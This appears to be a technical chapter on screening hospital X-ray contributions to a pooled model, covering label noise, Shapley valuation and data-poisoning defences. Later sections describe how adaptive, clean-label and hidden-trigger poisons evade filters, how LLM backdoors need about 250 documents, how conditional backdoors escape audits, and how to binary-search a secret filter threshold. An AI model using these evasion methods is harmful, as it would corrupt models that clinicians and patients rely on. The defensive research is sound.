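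The best evidence for removing flagged records without looking at them comes from Li and colleagues. They retrained networks without the flagged images in 22 settings, where about 5% to 60% of the labels were wrong. Test accuracy rose every time, by 11.6 points on average, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images made little difference. On clean data, removing flagged images changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points. These accuracies are averages over all test images, so they don't show whether accuracy fell for rare kinds of image.

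Down-weighting is gentler because correctly labelled films that get flagged keep some influence, for example if each flagged film counts for a fifth of a normal one. *One Round Is All You Need* describes FedNoRo, a federated method that gives less weight to updates from whole sites if their records fit the model unusually badly. Hospital D could lose influence just for following a stricter rule.

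A noise-robust loss limits the influence of surprising labels without flagging anything. Ordinary training uses the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the film's label, so the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. Generalised cross-entropy, one of the robust losses that *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) tests alongside confident learning, replaces it with

(1 − p^q) / q

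where q lies between 0 and 1. With q = 0.7, this can never exceed 1.43. When p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the ordinary loss becomes 6.6 times as large, but the robust loss only 2.5 times. A correctly labelled film of a rare condition also gets a low p at first, so the network may learn less from it too.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found existing noise-robust training methods inadequate for medical use, particularly when the labeling errors were real-world ones or the error rate was high. Its own modifications to these methods helped only marginally. The benchmark left out methods designed specifically for medical data because their code wasn't public.

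## Scoring contributions on held-out data

The enclave can filter outliers and check labels to find bad records. It can also measure how a whole contribution affects the trained model. It trains one model with the contribution and one without it, tests both on a held-out set, and rejects the contribution if it lowers accuracy. The experiments described below all ran outside enclaves.

### Reject on negative impact

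Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) called this rule "reject on negative impact" in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They showed that specially designed emails could corrupt SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from its users' mail. Their defence measures how each email affects training and leaves out those that do a lot of harm. It stopped some of the attacks.

A simple spam filter trains quickly enough to test the effect of each training email separately. The hospitals' model takes 22 minutes to train, so testing each of their 100,000 films would take more than four years. The enclave therefore has to test each hospital's contribution as a whole. It needs one model trained on all five hospitals and five models that each leave one hospital out, which together take as long as five full runs, or 110 minutes. If the enclave has already trained the five smaller models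 to look for wrong labels, it only needs to train the model on all five hospitals.

Small changes in accuracy are hard to tell from chance. Suppose the held-out set has 5,000 films and two models disagree on 100 of them. If each model is equally likely to be right about any of those 100, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of

√100 / 5,000 = 0.2 percentage points

A rule that rejects any fall in accuracy would reject a harmless contribution nearly half the time. If the hospitals tolerate a fall of 0.4 points, a contribution that actually lowers accuracy by 0.2 points will usually pass.

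### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The fall in accuracy when the enclave removes one contribution is called its leave-one-out value. This score can mislead when contributions overlap. Take a smaller pool with three contributors and these accuracies:

| Trained on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 50 |
| A | 70 |
| B | 70 |
| C | 60 |
| A and B | 72 |
| A and C | 80 |
| B and C | 80 |
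| A, B and C | 82 |

Removing A lowers accuracy from 82 to 80, so A's leave-one-out value is 2. B's is also 2, and C's is 10. A and B score low only because each can replace the other. Adding either one without the other raises accuracy by 20 points, and rejecting both would lower it by 22, far more than the 4 points their scores add up to.

Data Shapley deals with overlap by averaging a contribution's effect over every group it could join. It applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit. For contributor i in a pool of n, the score is

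φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where S runs over every group of contributors without i, v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on that group, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such groups of the same size.

The same score results from adding the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds. With three contributors there are six orders. A adds 20 points in the two orders where it comes first and 20 when it comes second after C. It adds only 2 when it comes second after B, and 2 in each of the two orders where it comes last:

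(20 + 20 + 20 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 6 = 11

B also gets 11. C adds 10 points wherever it comes in the order, so it gets 10. The three scores add up to 32, the full gain from 50 to 82.

Computing exact Shapley values for the five hospitals requires training 31 models, one for each possible group of hospitals. Each hospital's data is used in 16 of them, so the total work equals 16 full training runs, or about six hours. A pool of the same size divided among 20 contributors would need the equivalent of more than 500,000 full runs, or about 22 years. Randomly sampling the orders in which contributors could be added to the pool gives an estimate in much less time.

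### Copied data and free-riders

Now suppose A registers under a second name and submits the same records again, and the copy doesn't change any model's accuracy. The scores become:

| Contributor | Leave-one-out, before | Leave-one-out, after | Shapley, before | Shapley, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (both names together) | 2 | 0 | 11 | 14 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 11 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the pool pays by Shapley value, A earns three more points by copying, and B earns three fewer. Leave-one-out doesn't reward A for copying, because removing either copy leaves the held-out score unchanged.

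Leave-one-out also fails if a free-rider submits a copy of C's data as its own. Both contributions then score 0, although each has a Shapley value of 5. A pool that rejected every contribution that scored 0 would drop both and lose 10 points of accuracy.

A free-rider's dummy records might score near 0, but so might the records of an honest hospital whose patients resemble everyone else's. The enclave should therefore look for duplicates before it computes any scores, and the hospitals should not treat a low score as evidence of bad faith.

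### Estimates without retraining

An influence function estimates a record's value without training another model. It uses two gradients at the trained model's parameters, g for the record's loss and h for the average loss on the held-out set. Adding the record should lower the held-out loss roughly in proportion to

h · H⁻¹g

where H, the Hessian matrix, describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the parameters change. H has one row and one column per parameter. For ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, it would have over 600 trillion entries, so software has to approximate the calculation. The usual derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which is true of simple models but not of neural networks.

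In-Run Data Shapley instead computes scores during an ordinary training run. At each step, training moves the parameters against the gradients of the records in the current batch. If η is the step size, a record with gradient g lowers the held-out loss by approximately

η h · g

Under this approximation, the effects of the records in a batch add up, so this amount is also the record's Shapley value for that step. The code sums these values over all steps, which avoids retraining. However, the scores describe only that run, and reading the films in a different order would change them somewhat. Contributors could still gain by submitting records twice, because both copies receive credit.

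### Whether high scores pick better data than chance

Suppose the three-contributor pool has room for only two contributions. Choosing the two with the highest Shapley values gives A and B, with an accuracy of 72%. Either of the other pairs reaches 80%, so even choosing a pair at random would average 77%.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, prove that without assumptions about how accuracy depends on the data, no test based only on Data Shapley scores is guaranteed to beat guessing at which of two datasets trains the better model. The scores reduce the accuracies of all possible groups of contributors to one number per contributor, so very different pools can have identical scores. In one example, three contributors have the same scores whether each holds different data or two of them hold the same data. The proof also covers leave-one-out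 scores.

That is a worst-case result, however, and Wang and colleagues also show when Data Shapley works. If a dataset mixes clean and bad records, and replacing a clean record with a bad one never improves the model, Data Shapley ranks the records well enough to pick out the clean ones. Data Shapley may therefore work for scattered labelling errors, but it doesn't help against poisoning that leaves held-out accuracy unchanged.

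Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, found the same pattern in experiments on public tabular and text data, with models ranging from logistic regression to Llama-2-7B. Data Shapley sometimes did worse than random selection on data without added errors, but improved as they added more wrong labels. They think it did poorly because similar records have similarly high scores, so Data Shapley tended to pick duplicates or records from a single class.

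Their alternative, NASH, scores each record separately for every held-out example, then favors records that help with examples the chosen data don't yet cover. In the three-contributor pool, a method like this should pick C after A, because B mostly helps with cases A already covers. NASH beat both random selection and Data Shapley at every selection size in their main tests. However, they judged it by validation accuracy, the same measure the scores are built from, so the gains may be smaller on fresh data.

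Other recent results are mixed on whether to take only the top-scored records. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of the data, that doing so is a poor strategy when the budget is tight and many records are redundant. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) found that, for fine-tuning language models, taking half the examples from the top scores and half at random did better than taking only top-scored examples in three of five setups and worse in the other two.

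*Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (2025) reports more favourable results for Data Shapley. In its tests, each round released records with noise added for privacy. Choosing 60% of the records by Shapley score reached the target accuracy after about 25 rounds, while random selection failed to reach it in 100 rounds unless it used nearly all the data. But the Shapley method used every record in those 25 rounds to estimate the scores, which may explain part of its advantage.

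The scores also depend on choices with no obvious right answer. For example, *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) notes that a group too small to train a useful model could be given the score of an untrained model. If the three-contributor pool did this for every model trained on a single contribution, A and B would each drop from 11 to 9.3 and C would rise from 10 to 13.3, making C the most valuable. Another choice is how to weigh a missed pneumonia against a false alarm.

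The five hospitals mainly want to exclude harmful contributions, which is closer to what these scores do best. They don't have to pick a fixed number of contributions.

### Appraising data that stay hidden

In *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing*, Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun (2020) used influence functions to value a dataset before its owner hands it over. They protected the data with multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets parties compute a joint result from encrypted inputs. It requires no trusted hardware, but it is slow, so they kept the encrypted part small. The model owner computes the held-out gradient and the inverse Hessian without encryption, multiplies them and encrypts the result. The parties then compute the candidate dataset's gradient under encryption and multiply it by that result. Both parties can see either the score or only whether it passed a preset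 threshold.

Xu and colleagues tested the method by comparing its ranking of candidate datasets with the ranking from actual retraining. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical. For 100 candidate datasets of breast-cancer measurements, the correlation averaged 0.88. It was still 0.84 when up to half of the labels were wrong, and 0.81 when a third of the columns were missing, though results then varied more between runs. Buying the highest-scored dataset in each round often reduced the loss sooner than buying at random, and did so consistently when the labels were very noisy.

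The method failed in one test where the model had trained mostly on pictures of planes. The score ranked candidate datasets well when fewer than 45% of their pictures were cars (0.91) but poorly when more than 55% were (0.25). All these tests used logistic regression, so they don't show whether the scores would work for a deep network trained on X-rays. The protocol also assumes that both parties follow the rules, so a dishonest owner could have one dataset appraised and deliver another.

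In *Should We Combine Our Data?*, Haghifam, Patel and colleagues (2026) study whether two parties' data are compatible. Their measure is the number of mistakes that the best classifier of a given type makes on the combined data. If there are none, one classifier fits both datasets. If there are many, the parties may follow different labelling rules, as hospital D and its partners do.

A trusted party that could see both datasets could release this number with random noise of about 1/ε, where ε is the privacy limit of differential privacy. An enclave can play this role if both parties trust its code and hardware. At ε = 1, the noisy number is enough to distinguish 0 mistakes from 4 with over 90% reliability. Without a trusted party, the test is less precise. Haghifam and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers, the smallest number of mistakes it can reliably detect may grow at least in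 proportion to the number of features. The test loses little precision for a cut-off on a single measurement, such as age.

This is a theoretical result and would be hard to apply to X-rays. Every hospital has some wrong labels, so a simple classifier would always make some mistakes, and the test guarantees nothing when the number of mistakes is between 0 and its detection limit. A large neural network can memorise nearly every label, so it might make almost no mistakes even if the hospitals' rules conflict.

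### Where the held-out set comes from

All of these scores depend on the held-out set, and each possible source has its own bias:

| Source | Who could bias it | Whose patients it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The owner, for example to underpay a contributor | Those its own customers rarely treat |
| Neutral body | Its staff and the hospitals that supply its films | Those of hospitals too small to supply any |
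| Public data | Its publisher, and any contributor who downloads it | Those unlike the publishing hospitals' patients |
| A slice of every contribution | Each contributor, within its own slice | Those of hospitals outside the pool |

Public held-out data is the easiest to exploit, because a free-rider could download the held-out films and submit them as its contribution. The model would then do very well on them, and hashing would catch only exact copies.

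A test set drawn from every contribution represents the pool's patients best, but it can include bad data. If each of the five hospitals sets aside 1,000 random films, E's share will contain about 10 of its planted films, which show pneumonia but are labelled normal. A model trained with E's data learns to label films with the white square as normal, so its answers match the false labels. A model trained without E's data labels these films as pneumonia and is marked wrong on all 10. The planted films therefore raise E's score by about 10 in 5,000, or 0.2 percentage points.

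The enclave can avoid this by testing each contribution only on the other hospitals' slices. But that would judge D by its partners' labelling rule, and its 2,000 disputed films might lower its score. A hospital that treats unusual patients would also get no credit for improving the model on those patients.

Federated learning offers some evidence of how biased a participant's own test data can be. In VBFL, participants acting as validators retrain each update on their own data and vote according to the change in accuracy. *PoCQ* (Abed, Sabar and colleagues, 2026) tested VBFL with 20 simulated participants who held different mixes of colon-tissue images. Across runs with five kinds of attack, VBFL excluded honest participants in 25 of 80 cases, even at a lenient setting. This is probably because each validator compares updates with a model fitted to its own mix of classes.

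In its designers' own tests, PoCQ excluded honest participants in only 4 of 80 cases. Its validators need no labelled data because they compare the size and direction of each update with the median of the other updates they hold. Each participant first publishes a hash of its update and the size of the change in each part of the model. The validators publish the figures behind their votes, so anyone can recompute the size comparison. In tests with three, six and nine validators who voted against everyone, this check exposed all of them without removing an honest participant. PoCQ also caught all four participants who submitted exact copies of other updates, but none of the four who slightly altered the copies.

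The hospitals' enclave could publish similar evidence for a held-out test, such as the agreed threshold, a hash of the held-out set and a signed list of the accuracies with and without each contribution. Anyone could then recompute the verdict, but they would have to rely on attestation for the accuracies, because nobody outside the enclave can retrain the models.

PoCQ's comparison with the median fails once attackers make up half of the participants. Abed and colleagues note that tolerating that many attackers would require a trusted outside reference, such as a clean dataset, and someone would have to choose it.

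### Backdoors and subgroups

Even an unbiased held-out set doesn't reveal the backdoor if none of its films has a white square, because accuracy on ordinary films stays the same. Hospital E may get a good score, because removing its contribution also removes 19,800 clean films.

The enclave can look for the backdoor directly by adding possible triggers to held-out pneumonia films and counting how many predictions change to "normal". Trying squares in four corners, three sizes and three brightness levels gives 36 variants, or 72,000 predictions on 2,000 films, which take less than 15 seconds by the earlier estimate. A square might also change some predictions by covering part of the lung, so the enclave should repeat the test on the five models each trained without one hospital. If the predictions change under every model except the one trained without E, the backdoor almost certainly came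 from E.

This test finds only triggers similar to those on the list. It would probably miss a faint pattern spread over the whole film or a mark nobody thought to try.

Subgroup tests compare accuracy for particular groups, such as women over 80 or patients filmed with a portable machine. They could reveal the bias against single men in Hayes and Ohrimenko's credit-card experiment, but only if the held-out set records each customer's sex and marital status and someone thinks to test that combination. Testing many groups also causes false alarms. With 40 groups and the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce two false alarms on average.

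Rare groups are the hardest to test. Hospital B has 300 normal films from its portable machine, so a 5% slice contains about 15 of them, and one more error lowers accuracy for that group by 6.7 points. Setting aside 150 would make the test more reliable but leave only half of the films for training.

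## How clean-label and adaptive poisons pass the checks

Each check described so far measures a proxy for harm, such as distance from other records, a dominant direction in the data, disagreement with a model or held-out accuracy. None directly measures whether a record will make the model misbehave, which is what the hospitals want to know. A poisoner who knows which proxy a check uses can look for records that stay within the check's limit and still change the model.

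Suppose a filter removes every record that lies more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, and someone places 3% of the records 2.9 standard deviations above it. The filter removes none of them, but together they shift the mean by

0.03 × 2.9 ≈ 0.09 standard deviations

In a pool of 100,000 records, this is about 27 times the shift that chance would typically cause. The filter limits each record separately, so it doesn't limit the combined effect of many records that push in the same direction.

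The researchers below all ran their attacks on open data outside enclaves. Running the filters inside an enclave would not make them stronger, because they would compute the same scores.

### Staying within the limits of outlier tests

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang attacked the five classical outlier tests. They trained linear classifiers on public data and added poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean ones. On the Enron spam-detection dataset, about 124 poisoned emails raised the test error from 3% to 24%. On IMDB movie reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%. These figures are for whichever of the five tests worked best. The same tests stopped every older attack the researchers tried, because those attacks were not designed to evade a filter.

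The new attacks pass some of the tests by grouping the poisoned records closely together. The nearest-neighbour test passes even a very unusual record if it has several near copies, because these count as close neighbours. Grouping also helps against the reconstruction and training-loss tests, which fit a model to the data, because the model tends to fit a tight group more closely than scattered records. Koh and colleagues prove that grouping need not weaken the attack: for common two-class linear classifiers with fixed limits, copies of two distinct records can do whatever a spread-out set of the same size can do. Hashing would catch exact copies, but small random changes make the copies distinct.

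The sphere and slab tests measure distance from the class centres. Grouping poisoned records doesn't get them past these tests, because 3% of the data can barely move a centre. But this also makes the tests' limits easy to predict, so the attacker can search within them for the records that raise the error most, a method called constrained optimisation. An email dataset with 5,116 word counts leaves a lot of room for this search.

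The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test set and the training method. Someone at hospital E would know the training code but not the other hospitals' films. The attack raised the error from 1% to 8% on photographs of dogs and fish but hardly changed it on handwritten 1s and 7s. The digits result agrees with *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, which proved that the sphere and slab tests together protect that dataset when the poisoned share is small.

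This kind of poison makes the whole model worse, so a held-out test should catch it even when the outlier tests don't. If leaving out E's contribution cut the error from 24% to 3%, the enclave would reject that contribution. A backdoor is harder to catch because it leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged.

### Correct labels and a hidden trigger

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, built a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training data. They altered correctly labelled images, too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network represented each one much like an image from another class with the trigger added. In the hospital pool, E's poisoned films would show healthy lungs and carry the label "normal", but the network would represent them much like pneumonia films with a white square. A model trained on them learns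 to call such representations normal, so it misreads real pneumonia films when someone adds the square.

They tested the attack on ten random pairs of ImageNet classes. For each pair, they added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the same class, then retrained the last layer of an existing network to tell the two classes apart. The poisoned model classified 98.2% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 99.3% for a clean model. It classified only 43.7% of images with the trigger correctly, compared with 98.7% for the clean model.

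Saha and colleagues then ran the spectral-signature filter on the class they had poisoned, so it did not have to identify that class. The filter removed 135 images for each of the ten pairs. For eight pairs, all 135 were clean. For the other two, it removed 55 and 8 of the 100 poisoned images.

The setup may have put the filter at a disadvantage. The filter works best when training strengthens the network's response to the trigger, but here every layer except the last was frozen. The attacker also knew which network the victim would use. When the victim retrained three layers, accuracy on images with the trigger was 64.6%, compared with 50.4% when only the last layer was retrained. The hospitals might therefore weaken the attack by training their whole network from scratch. The poison also made up 11% of its class, which would be about 6,700 films in the pool, more than half of E's normal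 films.

Clean-label poisons usually pass label checks, but a label check might catch this one. A classifier that uses the same representations but wasn't trained on E's films would probably label many of the altered films as pneumonia. Saha and colleagues did not test this.

### Removing the gap between clean and poisoned records

Filters that examine representations rely on poisoned and clean records forming separate groups. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed attacks to break this assumption. The groups usually separate because the network learns that the trigger alone decides the label. Qi and colleagues also added the trigger to some images whose labels they left correct, so the network has to use the rest of the picture too. This keeps the poisoned images closer to the clean ones. They also used weaker,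 more varied triggers in the training data than when attacking the finished model.

They tested two versions of the attack on CIFAR-10, one that blends a faint pattern into the whole image and one that adds small patches. Each used 150 mislabelled images, about 3% of a class. The table compares them with two older attacks and includes SCAn, another filter that looks for two groups within a class.

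| Filter | Mislabelled images with a patch | Correctly labelled images with a trigger | Adaptive, blended pattern | Adaptive, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98% removed | 94% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 99% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |

Whichever of the four filters was used before retraining, the blended attack still succeeded at least 62% of the time and the patch attack at least 93%. Splitting the class in two gave silhouette scores of 0.11 and 0.09, about the same as for clean classes in the original tests of activation clustering. A cut-off that catches these poisons would therefore probably flag clean classes too.

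Removing most of the poison does not always stop the attack. The spectral filter removed 94% of the correctly labelled poison, leaving about eight poisoned images, but the attack still succeeded 41% of the time.

The adaptive attacks have weaknesses. Before any filtering, the blended version succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary blended attack. With 1,000 poisoned images instead of 150, the filters began to detect them again. Qi and colleagues also looked for a boundary between clean and poisoned representations when they already knew which images were poisoned, and found that the two still differed somewhat, so a better filter may be possible.

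At hospital E, the adaptive poison would still include pneumonia films labelled "normal". A network trained only on hospitals A to D should give most of those films a different label, however the pooled model represents them. Qi and colleagues tested only filters that look for separate groups, so their results don't show whether this check would work.

### A nearly constant number of poisoned documents

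Evidence from language models suggests that a poisoner may not need more records as the pool grows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave most of the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random text.

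With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. In fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

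This is a problem for filters that depend on the poison's share. In the spectral-signature method, a small amount of poison adds variance roughly in proportion to its share of the class. A set of 250 poisoned records makes up 0.42% of a class of 60,000 but only 0.0042% of a class of 6 million, so it adds about a hundredth as much variance to the larger class. If the result also holds for the pool's model, a larger class would make the poison harder to find but no less harmful.

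Souly and colleagues did not test a filter, so their main experiments don't show that the poisoned documents would pass one. Even a simple text-quality check might catch documents that turn into random text. They also studied only simple behaviours and didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. X-ray classifiers may behave differently.

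Souly and colleagues argue that publishing such results helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then adapt how they inspect the data and the model. A blind pool partly reverses this order, because the hospitals fix their acceptance criteria before anyone uploads data. E can prepare its films afterwards, and no analyst can respond if something in them looks odd.

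### Poison with no visible connection to its effect

A language model can also pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025). In one, they prompted a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, although the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters.

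The effect nearly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different model families, which seriously limits its use as an attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a version that works across families. They prompted a teacher to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or that another language model judged to favour it. One surviving answer, to a question about what an API is, was "A software intermediary". They then fine-tuned other models on the surviving answers and asked each model 50 questions about its favourite things.

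The researchers tested 11 defences on the data, including a control that removed 10% of the answers at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after some of these defences were applied. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defence | Ronald Reagan | United Kingdom | Catholicism | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 78% | 36% | 66% | 59% |
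| Activation clustering | 64% | 30% | 56% | 49% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 36% | 72% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 36% | 56% | 57% |
| Language-model judge with a full description of the attack | 68% | 32% | 46% | 55% |
| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 56% | 36% | 34% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing of every answer by another model | 24% | 52% | 32% | 22% |

Each model was asked 50 questions, so differences of about ten points may be chance. Draganov and colleagues say even the strongest defences had only marginal effects. Paraphrasing did cut the Reagan figure from 78% to 24%, but it did not reliably stop the attack.

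The judge with a full description of the attack removed at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers, partly because the researchers had already adapted the poison to this kind of check by deleting the answers that a similar judge flagged. The judge caught every poisoned example from two earlier attacks when it knew how those attacks worked, so the low removal rate was not simply due to a weak judge.

These datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, so the filters had no clean majority to compare them with. In the pool, E supplies only a fifth of the data. Draganov and colleagues also found that the attack depends on the proportion of answers that are poisoned, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked about as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, both 40% poisoned. The attack may therefore be much weaker in a pool where most contributors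 are honest. It matters mainly for pools that fine-tune a language model, for example on doctors' answers to patients.

### Combining filters

Using several filters forces the attacker to satisfy several limits at once, but this helps little if the filters measure similar things. Koh and colleagues designed their poison to pass all five outlier tests, although they ran the tests one at a time.

Combining different measures looks more promising. The Enron poison passes the outlier tests but lowers held-out accuracy. Qi and colleagues' poison passes the representation filters but has false labels. An attacker who wants to pass all of these checks has fewer options and may end up with a weaker attack. None of these studies tried an adaptive attack against such a combination.

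Each additional filter also removes clean data. If three filters each wrongly flag 1% of the films, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

That is nearly 3,000 of the pool's 100,000 films.

### Robust training and caps on influence

Robust training is designed to limit the effect of the poison that gets through. One simple method is regularisation, which penalises large parameters so that no single record can change the model much. Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty could make a classifier more vulnerable, because the classifier became less able to fit the few poisoned points. In their main experiments, the attacker knew how strong the penalty was.

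Another method limits the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise during training. This provides a form of differential privacy. In the simplest form, if changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, changing k records can multiply it by at most

e^(kε)

For E's 200 planted films, the factor is about 7.4 when ε is 0.01. When ε is 1, it is e²⁰⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit. The noise needed to lower ε to 0.01 would probably make the classifier useless. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, but none of the attacks above was tested against this kind of training.

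The pool could also cap each contributor's influence, for example by using at most 10,000 films from each hospital. If the enclave picks them at random, about 100 of E's 200 planted films remain. E can undo this by planting 400 films instead. A cap should work better against an attack that depends on the share of data that is poisoned, like Phantom Transfer, than against one that needs only a fixed number of records. A cap also fails if one organisation joins under several names. None of these studies tested caps against an adaptive attacker.

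### Certified defence by partitioning the data

A certified defence offers a mathematical guarantee. The enclave divides the training data into separate parts and trains a model on each. The models then vote on every new film. A poisoned record can affect only the model trained on its own part. If the winning label has a votes and the other label has b, an attacker who controls f parts can't change the result as long as

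a − b > 2f

The factor of 2 is there because each corrupted model can take a vote from the winner and give it to the loser.

Suppose a separate model is trained on each of five hospitals' data, and someone adds a white square to a film that shows pneumonia. The models from A, B, C and D call it pneumonia, while E's model calls it normal, so pneumonia leads by 3 votes. Changing one hospital's data can change only one vote, which shifts the lead by at most 2, so no single hospital could have changed the answer. A vote of 3 to 2 has a lead of only 1, so one hospital could reverse it. If an attacker controlled two hospitals, only a unanimous vote would be safe.

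The enclave can count how many held-out films the vote classifies correctly with a lead of at least 3 votes. If 80% of the films meet that standard, no single hospital could lower accuracy on that set below 80% by changing its training data.

Each of the five models trains on only a fifth of the data, so training all five takes about as much computation as one ordinary training run but gives up much of the benefit of pooling. A small hospital's model would be weak but would still have a full vote, and hospital D's model would vote according to D's stricter labelling rule.

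Dividing the pool by record instead of by hospital is no better here. An answer is guaranteed against 200 added films, which could land in any part, only if it leads by more than 400 votes. With 1,001 models, each would train on only about 100 films.

The proof covers adaptive attackers, even those who know every detail of the training, but only if the parts stay separate. A filter that runs across the whole pool would break the guarantee, because E's data could then influence which of A's films the filter removes. The guarantee also rules out only the possibility that one hospital changed the answer, so all five models could still be wrong.

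### Testing the finished model

The model owner usually receives the finished model and can examine its answers without opening any training records. Draganov and colleagues tried several such audits on their poisoned models. When they asked direct questions, a language-model judge found something odd in every evaluation of a model poisoned by the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another over several steps, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

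They then built a version that favours Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentions Ronald Reagan. Direct questions were much less effective at exposing it, because an auditor has to guess which subject triggers the behaviour. This shows how a conditional backdoor can evade an audit, although they did not adjust the poison to get past particular audit questions.

The hospitals' trigger test on held-out films has the same weakness. It could reveal E's white square even if the training data contained only faint versions of it, but the list would probably not include small patches of random colours like those Saha and colleagues used as triggers.

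### Checks compared by type of poison

Each percentage in the table is the share of poisoned records that a check removed. A dash means none of the studies named in the table tested that combination. All the results come from open data.

| Check | Crude error | Mislabelled backdoor | Clean-label poison | Adaptive poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range rules | Proposed, but not tested on faulty data (Akkus and colleagues) | — | — | — |
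| Classical outlier tests | — | — | — | Failed on Enron and IMDB (Koh and colleagues) |
| Spectral signatures | — | 98% of 150 (Qi and colleagues); 0 of 125 in another test (Hayase and colleagues) | 94% with a trigger in the data (Qi and colleagues); none for 8 of 10 class pairs with a hidden trigger (Saha and colleagues) | 10–13% (Qi and colleagues) |
| Activation clustering | — | 100% (Qi and colleagues) | 33% (Qi and colleagues) | 0% (Qi and colleagues) |
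| SPECTRE | — | 100% of 150 (Qi and colleagues); 0 of 15 (Hayase and colleagues) | 100% of images (Qi and colleagues); did not stop a text poison (Draganov and colleagues) | 0–7% (Qi and colleagues) |
| Confident learning | About half of the flags were right, and it missed many errors (Northcutt and colleagues) | — | — | — |
| Held-out accuracy | Data Shapley scores improved as wrong labels increased (Tian and colleagues) | Fell only from 92.0% to 91.5% (Qi and colleagues) | Fell only from 99.3% to 98.2% (Saha and colleagues) | Barely changed for a backdoor (Qi and colleagues); fell sharply on Enron (Koh and colleagues) |
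| Language-model judge | — | 100% with an odd trigger word, without a description of the attack (Draganov and colleagues) | — | At most 5.8%, even with a full description (Draganov and colleagues) |
| Direct questions to the finished model | — | — | Flagged every evaluation without a trigger, far fewer with one (Draganov and colleagues) | — |

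## What an accept-or-reject verdict reveals

The strongest attacks come from a poisoner who knows the filter, and a poisoner can learn part of what it needs from the filter's verdicts. Hospital E may have read the code, but it can't calculate its score in advance, because a pool-wide filter compares E's films with films E can't see. E has to learn from the verdicts instead. Another hospital may not want to poison anything but may be curious about its partners' patients. Verdicts can reveal something about them too, because the result of any check that compares contributions depends partly on other hospitals' records.

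### Finding a threshold in ten tries

Suppose the enclave rejects any contribution that contains a corner patch brighter than some secret limit, on a scale from 0 to 1. E submits films with a patch of brightness 0.5. If they pass, the limit lies above 0.5 and E tries 0.75. If they fail, it tries 0.25. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after ten answers E knows the limit to within

1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024

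and can plant squares just below it. This search needs a fixed limit and a single quantity to vary. A filter that weighs many features is harder to map, but E only has to find one harmful design that passes.

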